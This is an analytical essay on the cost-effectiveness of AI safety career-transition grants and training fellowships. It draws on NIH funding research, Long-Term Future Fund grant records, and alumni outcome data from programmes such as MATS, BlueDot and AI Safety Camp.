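In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied whether established researchers would switch topics for money, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes it sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to measure how close each of these funding calls was to the earlier publications of about 140,000 scientists who could have applied. By comparing who applied for what, Myers estimated how much extra money it took to make up for a topic being further from a scientist's earlier work.

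Scientists treated one standard deviation of distance from their current work as equivalent to a fourfold difference in expected funding. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. The virologist would want four times the funding to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one, though most outsiders would struggle to see why. An earlier version of the study put the price at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In a plain-language account, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants pay.

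Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four or five years.

These numbers look discouraging for anyone hoping to turn ordinary machine-learning researchers into safety researchers, but there are several reasons to expect it to be cheaper:

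- **The money isn't pay.** NIH grants mostly cover the costs of research, and a scientist can't use one to pay a mortgage. A career-transition grant goes to the person.
- **Equipment matters less.** A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a laboratory head who changes topic may have to replace several. A machine-learning engineer mainly needs computing power and can keep most of the same tools.
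- **A small field needs only a few people.** On average, a scientist in Myers's data applied for a given call about once in 1,800 opportunities. With 140,000 scientists to draw on, that still comes to roughly 77 applicants per call.

The third reason seems the most important. If 300,000 people worldwide had suitable machine-learning skills, AI safety would need only one in 300 of them to gain a thousand recruits. It makes sense to start with people whose work is already close to the field's. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected whether people applied about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. An engineer who tests language models for a living would probably rank near the top for a call on evaluations, but much lower for one on AI treaties.

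Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, and thought some scientists might be stuck on less useful topics as a result. Career-transition grants fill this gap, at least for individuals. But none of this economic research tested such a grant, so it only makes premise 2 plausible for people with nearby skills, and the premise remains doubtful for experienced leaders.

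### Will they find work, and will it be any good?

The American doctorate boom also shows how premise 3 can fail. In the early 1980s, universities employed about 17,000 scientists and engineers who had finished a doctorate within the past three years, and around half had faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but still only about 8,500 had faculty jobs. The additional people were all in temporary research posts or similar jobs. Romer blamed universities for using students as cheap research labour and training them only for academic careers.

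An AI safety fellowship could make the same mistake by training people for junior research jobs that don't exist. Premise 3 would be false if graduates went from one fellowship to the next, or if they only took jobs that similar candidates would otherwise have filled. The number of available supervisors limits how many graduates the field can employ.

Premise 4 concerns the quality of their research, which probably varies enormously. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of researchers and inferred how productive the researchers believed themselves to be from what they would give up for more research inputs. The inferred distribution was very skewed, and the study found that better ways of identifying talented scientists could bring large gains. Researchers may misjudge their own ability, but a flat true distribution would be surprising. Most of a programme's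 value may therefore come from one or two people in each cohort, and expanding it would add little if the selectors had already found them. The premise would be false if the lowest-ranked people admitted to a larger programme produced work that nobody used.

People who change fields aren't necessarily worse than those who stay. *The Elasticity of Science* suggests that more productive scientists tended to pursue the NIH's targeted grants, perhaps by enough to outweigh the cost of attracting them. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes research in which scientists who made a larger change of topic went on to produce higher-impact work, without publishing more or fewer papers. That research doesn't show that switching caused the improvement, since confident people may be more willing to switch.

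New recruits can also do harm. Asya lists misrepresenting ideas to the public, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. In Asya's personal judgement, the benefits have still been considerably larger, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried.

Premise 5 fails if AI systems take over the work before the newcomers become good at it, or if the most important decisions about AI are made before then. A newcomer who takes a six-month course and then does two years of junior work needs two and a half years to become good at the work.

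Premise 6 fails if higher salaries for experienced people, more grantmakers, or simply saving the money would do more good per dollar. Training also requires people who could be doing other work. Asya thinks that many of the people whom organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could found or help lead a training organisation, and should. If so, each new programme takes some research away from the field, regardless of its budget. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, whom Asya interviewed, described MATS and Redwood as two different philosophies of how to get more safety research done. Shlegeris found it very unclear which had worked better, but thought MATS was at least competitive. A researcher has no obvious reason to overrate a training programme, so this judgement is some evidence in favour of MATS, but it concerns MATS as a whole, not what MATS would achieve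 with an additional dollar.

### What an extra year of research costs

Most of these considerations fit into one formula. The cost of adding one researcher for one year is

cost per place ÷ (J × C × D × T × P)

where

- J is the share of participants who take safety jobs
- C is the counterfactual share, meaning the share of those people who wouldn't have taken safety jobs without the programme
- D is the share who don't displace someone of similar ability
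- T is how many years they stay
- P is how productive they are compared with a standard researcher

An imaginary fellowship has 100 places at $40,000 each, for a total of $4 million. Sixty participants get safety jobs, 18 of whom (30%) wouldn't have done so without the fellowship. Half of the 18 take posts that somebody just as good would have filled, which leaves nine additional people. If they stay for three years and are half as productive as a standard researcher, they do the equivalent of 13.5 researcher-years of work. The fellowship therefore costs about $296,000 per additional researcher-year.

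That is only the cost of training. The nine people also need salaries for a combined 27 years of work. At $200,000 a year, those salaries come to $5.4 million and raise the total to about $696,000 per researcher-year. In the imaginary field with the $1 billion budget, one more researcher was worth five salaries, or $1 million a year, so the fellowship would be worth funding there if supervision and other costs came to less than about $300,000 per researcher-year.

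Since the inputs multiply, halving any of J, C, D, T or P doubles the training cost. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones a funder knows least about. The ranges below are guesses, and each row changes one input while keeping the others as they were:

| Input | Starting value | Range | Training cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per place | $40,000 | $80,000 to $20,000 | $593,000 to $148,000 |
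| Share who take safety jobs | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $444,000 to $222,000 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | $889,000 to $148,000 |
| Share not displacing others | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | $741,000 to $165,000 |
| Years stayed | 3 | 1 to 6 | $889,000 to $148,000 |
| Relative productivity | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2 | $1.48 million to $74,000 |

Relative productivity makes the most difference, because research ability is so skewed. The share of participants who take safety jobs makes the least difference, although it's one of the easiest figures for a programme to collect and advertise.

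Multiplying averages together can also be misleading. Suppose that out of ten participants who take safety jobs, one has a productivity of 3.2 and the other nine have a productivity of 0.2. The average is 0.5, as before. If the most productive participant would have entered the field anyway, and each of the others had a one-in-three chance of being there only because of the programme, the counterfactual share is still 0.3. But the programme can no longer count the most productive participant's work as a benefit, so the cost per researcher-year rises from $296,000 to $741,000. If instead that person entered only because of the programme, and the overall counterfactual share stayed at 0.3, the cost would fall to about $123,000. The first case is probably more common, because very able and determined people seem more likely to enter the field without help.

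The formula also suggests that expensive places can be good value. A programme for experienced machine-learning engineers might cost $150,000 per place, mostly for living costs. The same share, 60%, take safety jobs and stay for three years. Of those, however, 60% wouldn't have moved without the money, 80% don't displace anyone, and they are as productive as a standard researcher. An extra researcher-year then costs about $174,000 in training, around 40% less than in the original example, even though each place costs nearly four times as much.

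## Upskilling and career-transition grants to individuals

A funder that wants to move an experienced engineer into AI safety can pay the engineer's living costs for six months of independent study, without a programme. The Long-Term Future Fund made many grants to individuals before it closed in 2026, some of them for this purpose. Its managers often explained their decisions in detail, but it is much harder to find out what the recipients did afterwards.

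### From application to final report

Jay Bailey was a software engineer in Brisbane with three and a half years' experience and almost no knowledge of machine learning. In 2022 Bailey asked the fund for money to study full-time, and later described applying in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. The fund advised applicants who already had a learning plan to spend an hour or two on the form. Bailey took longer and spent days agonising over how much to ask for.

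Other funders ask applicants for similar materials. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* requires a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any university transcripts. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* also asks for samples of recent work, milestones, and an explanation of how the work could eventually reduce catastrophic risk. BlueDot may then contact a referee or an outside expert, and interviews the more promising applicants.

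*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers sixteen months of grants, describes the Long-Term Future Fund's rule of thumb for setting grant amounts. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn in industry for similar work in the same place, and took 70% of that. If the applicant had asked for a similar amount, the fund manager approved the request. Otherwise the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to reduce a large request than to increase a small one. Bailey proposed three amounts, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of a contractor's salary at the time, and received 75% plus a budget for tutoring and computing. The fund lists the grant as $79,120.

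Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wanted stipends high enough that able people wouldn't all stay in industry, but low enough to put off anyone looking for easy money with little supervision. Habryka also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, since they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, a grant of 70% of someone's industry salary is worth only 50–58% of it, unless the manager adds something for these costs.

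The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, could refuse grants the managers recommended. In 2019 it refused one for $20,000 because the grant didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor paid for it instead.

After receiving a grant, people may have a lot of freedom. Bailey had planned to go deeper into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but after a couple of months switched to the transformer networks behind language models. Without that change, Bailey would probably not have got into MATS. BlueDot supervises its grantees more closely, expecting a short weekly written update, regular conversations about whether to continue or change the plan, and a final report on what the person produced and learned.

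None of these funders promises a job after the grant. A BlueDot grantee who finds a full-time job early returns any unspent money, and Coefficient may reduce or shorten a grant if the recipient starts earning other income. Bailey's place at MATS came with its own stipend, so Bailey still owed the fund six to eight weeks of study and planned to complete them after MATS.

### Why the managers said yes

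The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes an early upskilling grant of $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. The plan included working through textbooks, programming well-known algorithms from scratch and keeping a public index of safety papers. This was Habryka's least confident recommendation of the round, because Habryka did not know Lummis well and had no time to look into the references. But Lummis had already run a successful event for the fund and could help build a community in Montreal. Habryka also thought that time to reflect might stop a new researcher from going straight into making AI more powerful. Habryka was comfortable with fewer checks because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do harm.

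In the same round, Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, got $30,000 to work independently on AI forecasting while looking for a new position. Habryka argued that helping someone the community already trusted was cheaper than finding a newcomer. Low salaries had also left people in the field with few savings, so those who lost a job had to put short-term income ahead of learning. Habryka had read a little of McCaslin's research and thought it looked promising, but it wasn't the reason for the grant, and Habryka intended to examine any second application much more closely.

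By 2023 the fund was supporting people who had come through the new training programmes. Joseph Bloom, whom a referee placed among the top three participants at ARENA, received $50,000 for six months of interpretability research. This was more a research grant than an upskilling grant, but the manager, Thomas Larsen, treated it partly as a substitute for a job. Larsen thought people generally got more done in an organisation than alone, and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs. These were very competitive, and Bloom might well not get one. In that case, Larsen thought it was better to pay for independent work. Bloom later won more funding, and Anthropic's researchers mentioned the work in one of their updates.

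These reasons are sensible, but Habryka and Larsen didn't say what result would make them regret the grants, which makes the decisions hard to judge later.

### What the fund's record shows

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund made 327 grants totaling $12.16 million. It accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (refusals without a full assessment). In the second half of 2021, it had distributed $2.08 million to 34 grantees (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *December 2021*). The average grant therefore fell from about $61,000 to $37,000, while the number of grants per month more than tripled.

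The fund published one-line summaries of its 2022–23 grants, except those to 52 grantees who asked it not to. Twenty-eight summaries mention upskilling or skilling up. Those grants total about $800,000 and range from $1,000 to $110,000, with a median of $19,000. Adding grants for courses, self-study, career changes and tests of fit brings the count to about 60 and the total to roughly $1.4 million, still only just over a tenth of the money. Some grants are hard to classify. Bailey's, for example, is listed only as support for "work in ML for AI Safety".

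The best outside check on the fund covers an earlier period. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public traces of everyone funded in the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, who had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had done relative to expectations:

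| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they account for about 40% of the money. Sempere's summary gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is lower than the table implies. Leaving out the six grants with very little information raises the rate to 65%, but those six account for more than a third of the money. Sempere at first assumed that silence meant failure, then followed up some of the grants and found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

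Sempere worked alone, did a quick web search on each person and made a judgement. The detailed verdicts went only to some of the fund's managers, because a bad public review could hurt a researcher who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, nobody else can check most of the verdicts. One of the two published examples relies largely on the grantee's own account of his project, a community centre in Moscow.

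A bigger problem is that hardly any of these were upskilling grants. Of the 21 grants in the April 2019 round, only Lummis's mentioned upskilling in its description. The rest went to things like forecasting software, videos, workshops and research. Sempere did notice that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This is a little worrying for upskilling grants, which go to people who don't yet have that experience.

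In 2023 a reader asked the fund what share of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work in the field several years later. A member of the fund's team replied that it had little data on this because it had made such grants in large numbers for only a few years, though it had made Lummis's grant in 2019. Lightweight internal checks suggested that the grants often sped up people's progress. The fund was also working on retrospective evaluations with a focus on upskilling grants, using outside evaluators if possible, and hoped to share data within a few months.

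Those evaluations don't seem to have appeared before the fund closed. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its acceptance rates imply that in 2022–23 alone it rejected around 330 applications after a proper assessment. Following up with the individual applicants in that group would have given a rough idea of what happens to similar people without a grant. It is disappointing that the fund never published even this comparison, given how much data it had and that other grantmakers were asking to see it.

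### Coefficient's career grants

Coefficient's programme for individuals is broader. It pays for master's degrees, doctorates, law school, professional certificates, unpaid internships and independent study. Applicants can be at any career stage and from any country. One of its examples is a professor taking a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, a copy of the funder's grant records, lists one group of awards from February 2022 at about $4.8 million over two years.

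Coefficient may reject a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere, because it wants its money to make a difference. This avoids paying for a degree that someone else would have paid for, but Coefficient may still fund people who would have changed careers without a grant, perhaps by using savings or studying in the evenings.

The programme's page profiles four past recipients:

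- Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning and joined the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Bryce Cai planned to study technical AI safety, took an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio instead, and got a full-time job there.
- Robi Rahman studied AI part-time for four months, later worked at the research group Epoch AI, and is now at MIRI.
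- Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with one grant, and started a doctorate at Cambridge with a second.

These are good outcomes, but Coefficient chose which recipients to feature and doesn't say how many others found safety jobs. It also doesn't appear to have published a survey of the programme's recipients. Its 2020 and 2023 surveys are no substitute, since they mostly missed people who had left the field.

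Two of the profiles describe what would have happened without the grant. Abungu would probably have had to do other work to pay for the doctorate, and Cai estimates that the move into AI safety would have come several months later. The cost of adding a year of research depends heavily on the length of that delay. A rough calculation can start from a grant of $28,500, the average for the 28 upskilling grants above, and assume that 40% of recipients enter the field, half of those don't displace anyone, and they are half as productive as a standard researcher. If each starts a year earlier than they otherwise would have, the grants cost $285,000 per extra researcher-year, about the same as the hypothetical fellowship in the previous section. If each starts only four months earlier, the cost is $855,000. Individual grants are cheap per person, but speeding people up by a few months isn't enough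 to make them good value, so they also need to bring in some people who would never have entered the field.

### What individual grants can do that programmes can't

Individual grants can start at any time, while cohort programmes take people only on fixed dates. This flexibility matters most for somebody who has just lost a job or received an offer from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time in 2022–23 was 29 days. BlueDot aims to respond within two weeks and Coefficient within six. EA Funds, the CEA project that ran the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that applicants who wait too long for money may settle for a doctorate or a secure but less useful job.

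These grants can also reach people who live far from London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often for little money. In April 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $6,000 to someone who wanted to study full-time for six months and start a research group in Buenos Aires. Abungu went on to work with a programme that trains AI governance researchers in Africa. Bailey studied in Brisbane and founded a discussion group there. But legal limits prevent BlueDot from sending money to some countries, including India and China, which rules out many capable engineers.

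These grants are also a cheap way to test whether someone suits the work. The Long-Term Future Fund once paid $1,000 for three months of upskilling, with the stated purpose of testing the person's fit for a career in alignment. A test is only useful if people act on a bad result, and they may not want to. Bailey's loose rule was to leave the field after failing to get a job and being refused funding twice. BlueDot now asks applicants to name decision points in advance, which should help.

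### What can go wrong for the person who takes one

Working alone is hard for a beginner, as Bailey's later experience shows. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* covers the period after the upskilling grant. Bailey became interested in interpretability at MATS and accepted six months of funding for a project with Bloom. It became clear only afterwards that Bailey wasn't suited to this kind of research. Bailey struggled to put in the hours, blamed a lack of discipline, and put off asking Bloom for help. Eventually the two found a better arrangement, in which Bailey did the programming tasks that Bloom hadn't got round to.

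A manager would probably have spotted the problem sooner. Bergal and colleagues acknowledged that their grants came without an office, health insurance or operational support, and offered less financial security than a job. Weekly check-ins or tutors can replace some of a manager's supervision. Bailey, who had tutors for mathematics and machine learning, thought they cost little compared with the salary the grant was replacing. But both check-ins and tutors make an individual grant more like a training programme and take up more of somebody's time.

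Some people also go from grant to grant without getting a job. At least seven of the grants on the 2022–23 list supported people after MATS, and one of the managers noted that such programmes offer fewer natural routes into a supervised job than an internship does. But repeat funding can be worthwhile. Alexander Turner received a series of grants from 2019 onwards, including $220,000 for a full year's research in 2023. Habryka disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but thought these were probably among the fund's best grants in recent years. Turner had a body of work to show by then, unlike someone who is still preparing after three grants.

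The most serious risk is to people who give up secure work. BlueDot Impact requires a full-time commitment and doesn't let grantees keep even a part-time job. *The Bridge*, an early plan for its transition grants, described the field's biggest bottleneck as "getting the right people to go all-in". That may be true, but a grantee whose attempt fails may lose a career, whereas the funder loses only the grant. People with savings, no children and an employer who would have them back can most easily take that risk.

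Funding can also disappear halfway through a career transition. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer. By its managers' ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In mid-2023 it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still cleared it. Someone who left a job in summer 2022 expecting to renew a six-month grant would have reapplied around the time the bar rose. A funder with plenty of money could reduce this risk by adding a few months of pay for a job search, so that people whose transition fails don't have to take the first job they find. Habryka's argument for funding McCaslin also applies here.

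About a year after MATS, the British government's AI task force, which became the AI Security Institute, hired Bailey to evaluate AI models. The job used both the engineering skills Bailey already had and the knowledge of language models gained along the way. According to Asya, Marius Hobbhahn also began with a Long-Term Future Fund grant, for research alongside a doctorate. Hobbhahn later founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, but attended MATS first and has said Apollo wouldn't exist without it, so the grant deserves only part of the credit.

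### Individual grants in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund still had money when it closed. A departing manager explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it closed because other funders now make many career-transition grants and the managers had other work they thought would do more good. Grants to individuals were also among those that caused CEA disproportionate legal trouble. The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applicants and similar projects, and to give about $0.9 million to a successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund.

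An individual who wants money to move into AI safety now has several places to apply:

| Funder | Size of grant | Suitable for | Awarded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No stated limits | Degrees, internships, study and career exploration | No total on its programme page |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Short projects and exploration | $4.3 million in 1,359 grants |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | Full-time career changes, but rarely degrees | $5.3 million in 84 grants |
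| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | New projects by individuals or organisations | First report due by the end of 2026 |

BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants average about $3,200 and its Career Transition Grants about $63,000. Rapid Grants suit people who want to try something before leaving a job. BlueDot is among the biggest grantees of Coefficient's capacity-building team, and in May 2026 the two began several weeks of jointly assessing applications to Coefficient's programme. An applicant rejected by one may therefore struggle to get an independent opinion from the other.

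The Transformative AI Fund, like its predecessor, accepts applications from individuals at any time, but it has a different view of what the field lacks. EA Funds argues that there are already many ways to find and develop people, including upskilling grants, and far fewer ways to start the organisations that could employ them. It hopes that small early grants will persuade more people to become founders. The fund has a new full-time team and no track record yet. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. The new fund has promised to assess impact in quarterly reports. If these cover what happens to individual grantees after the money runs out, and to some rejected applicants, they will answer the question that the Long-Term Future Fund left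 open.

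## What training programmes and fellowships achieve

Bailey's trouble with working alone is a fair argument for training programmes, which supply mentors, deadlines and colleagues. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes in AI safety, according to Thomas-Walters (2026) in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who hadn't taken part. The other figures they publish are good enough for a rough estimate of what a funder gets for its money.

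### From online courses to doctorates

| Form | Length | Cost per participant | Places and applicants | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online course | 25 to 40 hours (BlueDot Impact) | £440 (BlueDot, 2022) | 342 places, 450 applicants | Introduce the subject |
| Bootcamp | 8 days (ML4Good) to about 5 weeks (ARENA) | About €1,500 (ML4Good) | About 20 places, 130–150 applicants (ML4Good) | Build practical skills quickly |
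| Part-time project | A few weeks (AI Safety Camp) | $600 to $3,000 | About 100 places a year | Give people a first research project |
| Full-time fellowship | 9 weeks (Pivotal) to 5 months (Astra) | Stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, plus much larger overheads (Pivotal) | About 120 places, 2,200 applicants (MATS) | Produce research and help people get hired |
| PhD funding | Around 5 years | About $60,000 a year | Universities decide | Train independent researchers |

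The cheapest training programmes mostly reach people still deciding whether to enter the field. BlueDot Impact accepted three-quarters of applicants to its *2022 AI alignment course*, and now lets people take a course over several weeks or in one intensive week. ML4Good pays all the costs of its residential bootcamps, which have a technical track and a governance track. ARENA expects more commitment. *Programs Directory*, a personal list of such programmes, describes it as turning people with basic coding skills into research engineers and covering their travel, meals and accommodation.

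The table's costs for part-time projects such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR are for AI Safety Camp only. They come from the camp's proposed annual budget of $60,000 to $300,000, as reported by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy that the organisers commissioned to assess the camp.

Fellowships cost far more because they pay people to work full-time and usually provide an office, computing power and research managers. They also differ in what they teach. Astra's current fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, looks for people who can identify an important problem and carry a solution through, according to PulseAugur's *Astra fellowship cultivates AI safety strategists and implementers*. A doctorate is by far the most expensive option, but part of the money buys research rather than training, because a PhD student produces research for most of those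 five years.

In summer 2026, MATS changed how it selects people. According to MATS, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short and then scored the rest. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The roughly 600 highest scorers could apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. About 120 got offers, and others went on a waiting list.

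### What Coefficient Giving will pay for

Many of these programmes depend on Coefficient, which has a standing request for proposals to train people or otherwise build the field. Rose and Bergal announced the request in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* in August 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. It replaced part of a 2021 request for outreach projects.

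The Coefficient Giving request covers courses, bootcamps, fellowships and internships, but also conferences, local groups, podcasts, books, careers advice and shared offices. Individuals and organisations can apply, for part-time or full-time projects. Coefficient won't provide general funding for an academic laboratory's research, although it might pay for a training programme the laboratory runs. It has already funded many programmes in technical alignment and suspects that other subjects are more neglected. Its examples are computing-power governance and information security, which Zurek also thought the field was short of.

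The grants have no set size. UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI*, a notice to the university's researchers, gives the average as around $300,000, which would have paid for about 100 people at AI Safety Camp's higher budget. Coefficient originally expected to make most decisions within eight weeks but now expects to take three months, which fits its grantmakers' complaints about being overstretched.

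The request was still open "until further notice" in August 2026. It may not stay open, because a parallel request for AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said it wanted staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves, which is a move towards active grantmaking.

### How many fellows, and trained for what

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Some will be counted twice, since *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that more than 10% of alumni had done another fellowship. But the total is still large for a field in which McAleese counted only about 1,100 people a year earlier.

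Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, while MATS, a prestigious programme, accepts about 5.5%. These rates make entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to five, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 14% chance of at least one offer.

More importantly for funders, many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for because they think too few of their many applicants are good enough. If they are right, funding more places won't produce more fellows unless they lower their standards or recruit more widely. But they may well be wrong about some of those they reject. Zurek notes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance, and a programme with thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

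Most fellowships train researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes prepare people for research, despite broad agreement that it is not the most neglected kind of work. Only about seven fellowships, which will produce around 300 fellows in 2026, prepare people for non-research jobs such as operations, field-building and grantmaking. Zurek identified another 15 to 20 for governance and policy, with a total output probably in the mid-hundreds. Within technical research, most fellowship teams run experiments on language models rather than working on theory.

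*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes by subject and by how prepared an applicant should be, and puts MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows programme in its most advanced group. The sorting is rough, as its author acknowledges, but it could make existing selection work more useful, since an applicant whom MATS rejects may be ready for a bootcamp or suited to a governance fellowship. Zurek suggests that programmes let strong candidates rejected elsewhere go straight to interview.

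### Where MATS alumni end up

According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants have gone on to work on AI safety and 10% have founded an AI safety organisation. An earlier alumni study shows what such a figure includes.

In 2024 MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. One person was working on making AI more capable. The 78% figure uses a generous definition of working in the field, since it includes interns and people who live on short research grants because they can't find a job.

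About 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share working in AI safety could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them did, to 90%, if all of them did. If they were half as likely to work in the field as the people who replied, it would be about 57%. That seems a reasonable guess, since people whose careers have gone badly have less reason to fill in the form.

A smaller follow-up gives a less flattering picture. After the ten-week programme of early 2024, 36 fellows took a four-month extension to finish their research. MATS reached 18 of them about five months after it ended:

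- 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% did some safety-related work.
- 33% were independent researchers and 22% were doing doctorates.
- Only 6% were at a technical safety organisation.
- 17% had no work.

Most had hoped to join an existing organisation, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. It called the unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. Eighteen people is a tiny sample, and funders have much more money now than in December 2024. But mentors had endorsed these fellows for extra time, so one would expect them to do better than average.

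A third survey, from 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that these come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Unlike better skills, which add to what the field can do, a stronger CV may only change which applicant gets a job.

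### BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and the rest

BlueDot's best evidence comes from following up the 342 people on its 2022 alignment course. Staff estimated from application forms that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, they surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of safety-motivated work. They concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Looking people up avoids much of the bias that arises when some alumni don't answer a survey, but BlueDot itself judged what counted as safety work.

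BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports an increase of 105 in the number of participants working in AI safety. Of these, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot judged that most of them wouldn't be working in the field otherwise. The other 85 already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claims only that the course got them there sooner or made them more useful. So the course redirected at most about 6% of participants into AI safety.

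Even this may be too high. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the period BlueDot was measuring, and drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have become interested in safety without taking a course. Still, redirecting 6% of participants would be very cheap at £440 per participant, or roughly £7,500 for each person redirected.

Holton and Yagudin reached a similar percentage for AI Safety Camp using a different method. They looked up 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had no AI publications beforehand and at least one afterwards, not counting work from the camp itself. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. They also surveyed all past participants, but only 24 replied, about 10%. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal, which would be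 1.6% of all participants if nobody who ignored the survey had changed direction.

Arb estimated that, overall, 5–10% of the camp's participants became researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field, at a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 each. Holton had expected almost no real changes of direction and was surprised by the number of clear cases. Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and they and the camp's organisers commented on a draft, but the investigation was otherwise independent. Thomas-Walters found no other programme among the 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had a special reason to do so, because it was struggling to raise money.

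ARENA publishes reports on its own cohorts, including Li, JamesH and Fox's *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*. Thomas-Walters noticed that programmes that publish proper reports, such as ARENA and MATS, tend to give more modest figures and state their limitations. The most impressive figures appear in advertisements and appeals. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the governance fellowship Talos gave a figure of 70% (58 of 83) in a request for donations. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such a role or giving the number of graduates.

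Only two of the 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none chose its measures of success before a cohort began. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found that about 80% of alumni across nine fellowships were still in the field, but this gives only limited support to MATS's figure. Clay produced the number without a formal definition of safety work. The dataset also has over 200 alumni from MATS and only 11 from IAPS, so MATS strongly influences the result.

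### What a placement rate leaves out

A fellowship's placement rate doesn't show how many fellows would have entered AI safety without it, because programmes select people who already want to work in the field and have the ability to get in. A fellowship that chose 100 people who were all certain to enter the field, and then taught them nothing, could advertise a placement rate of 100%. Real programmes are far better than this, but Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that because of this selection "you'll never know the counterfactual".

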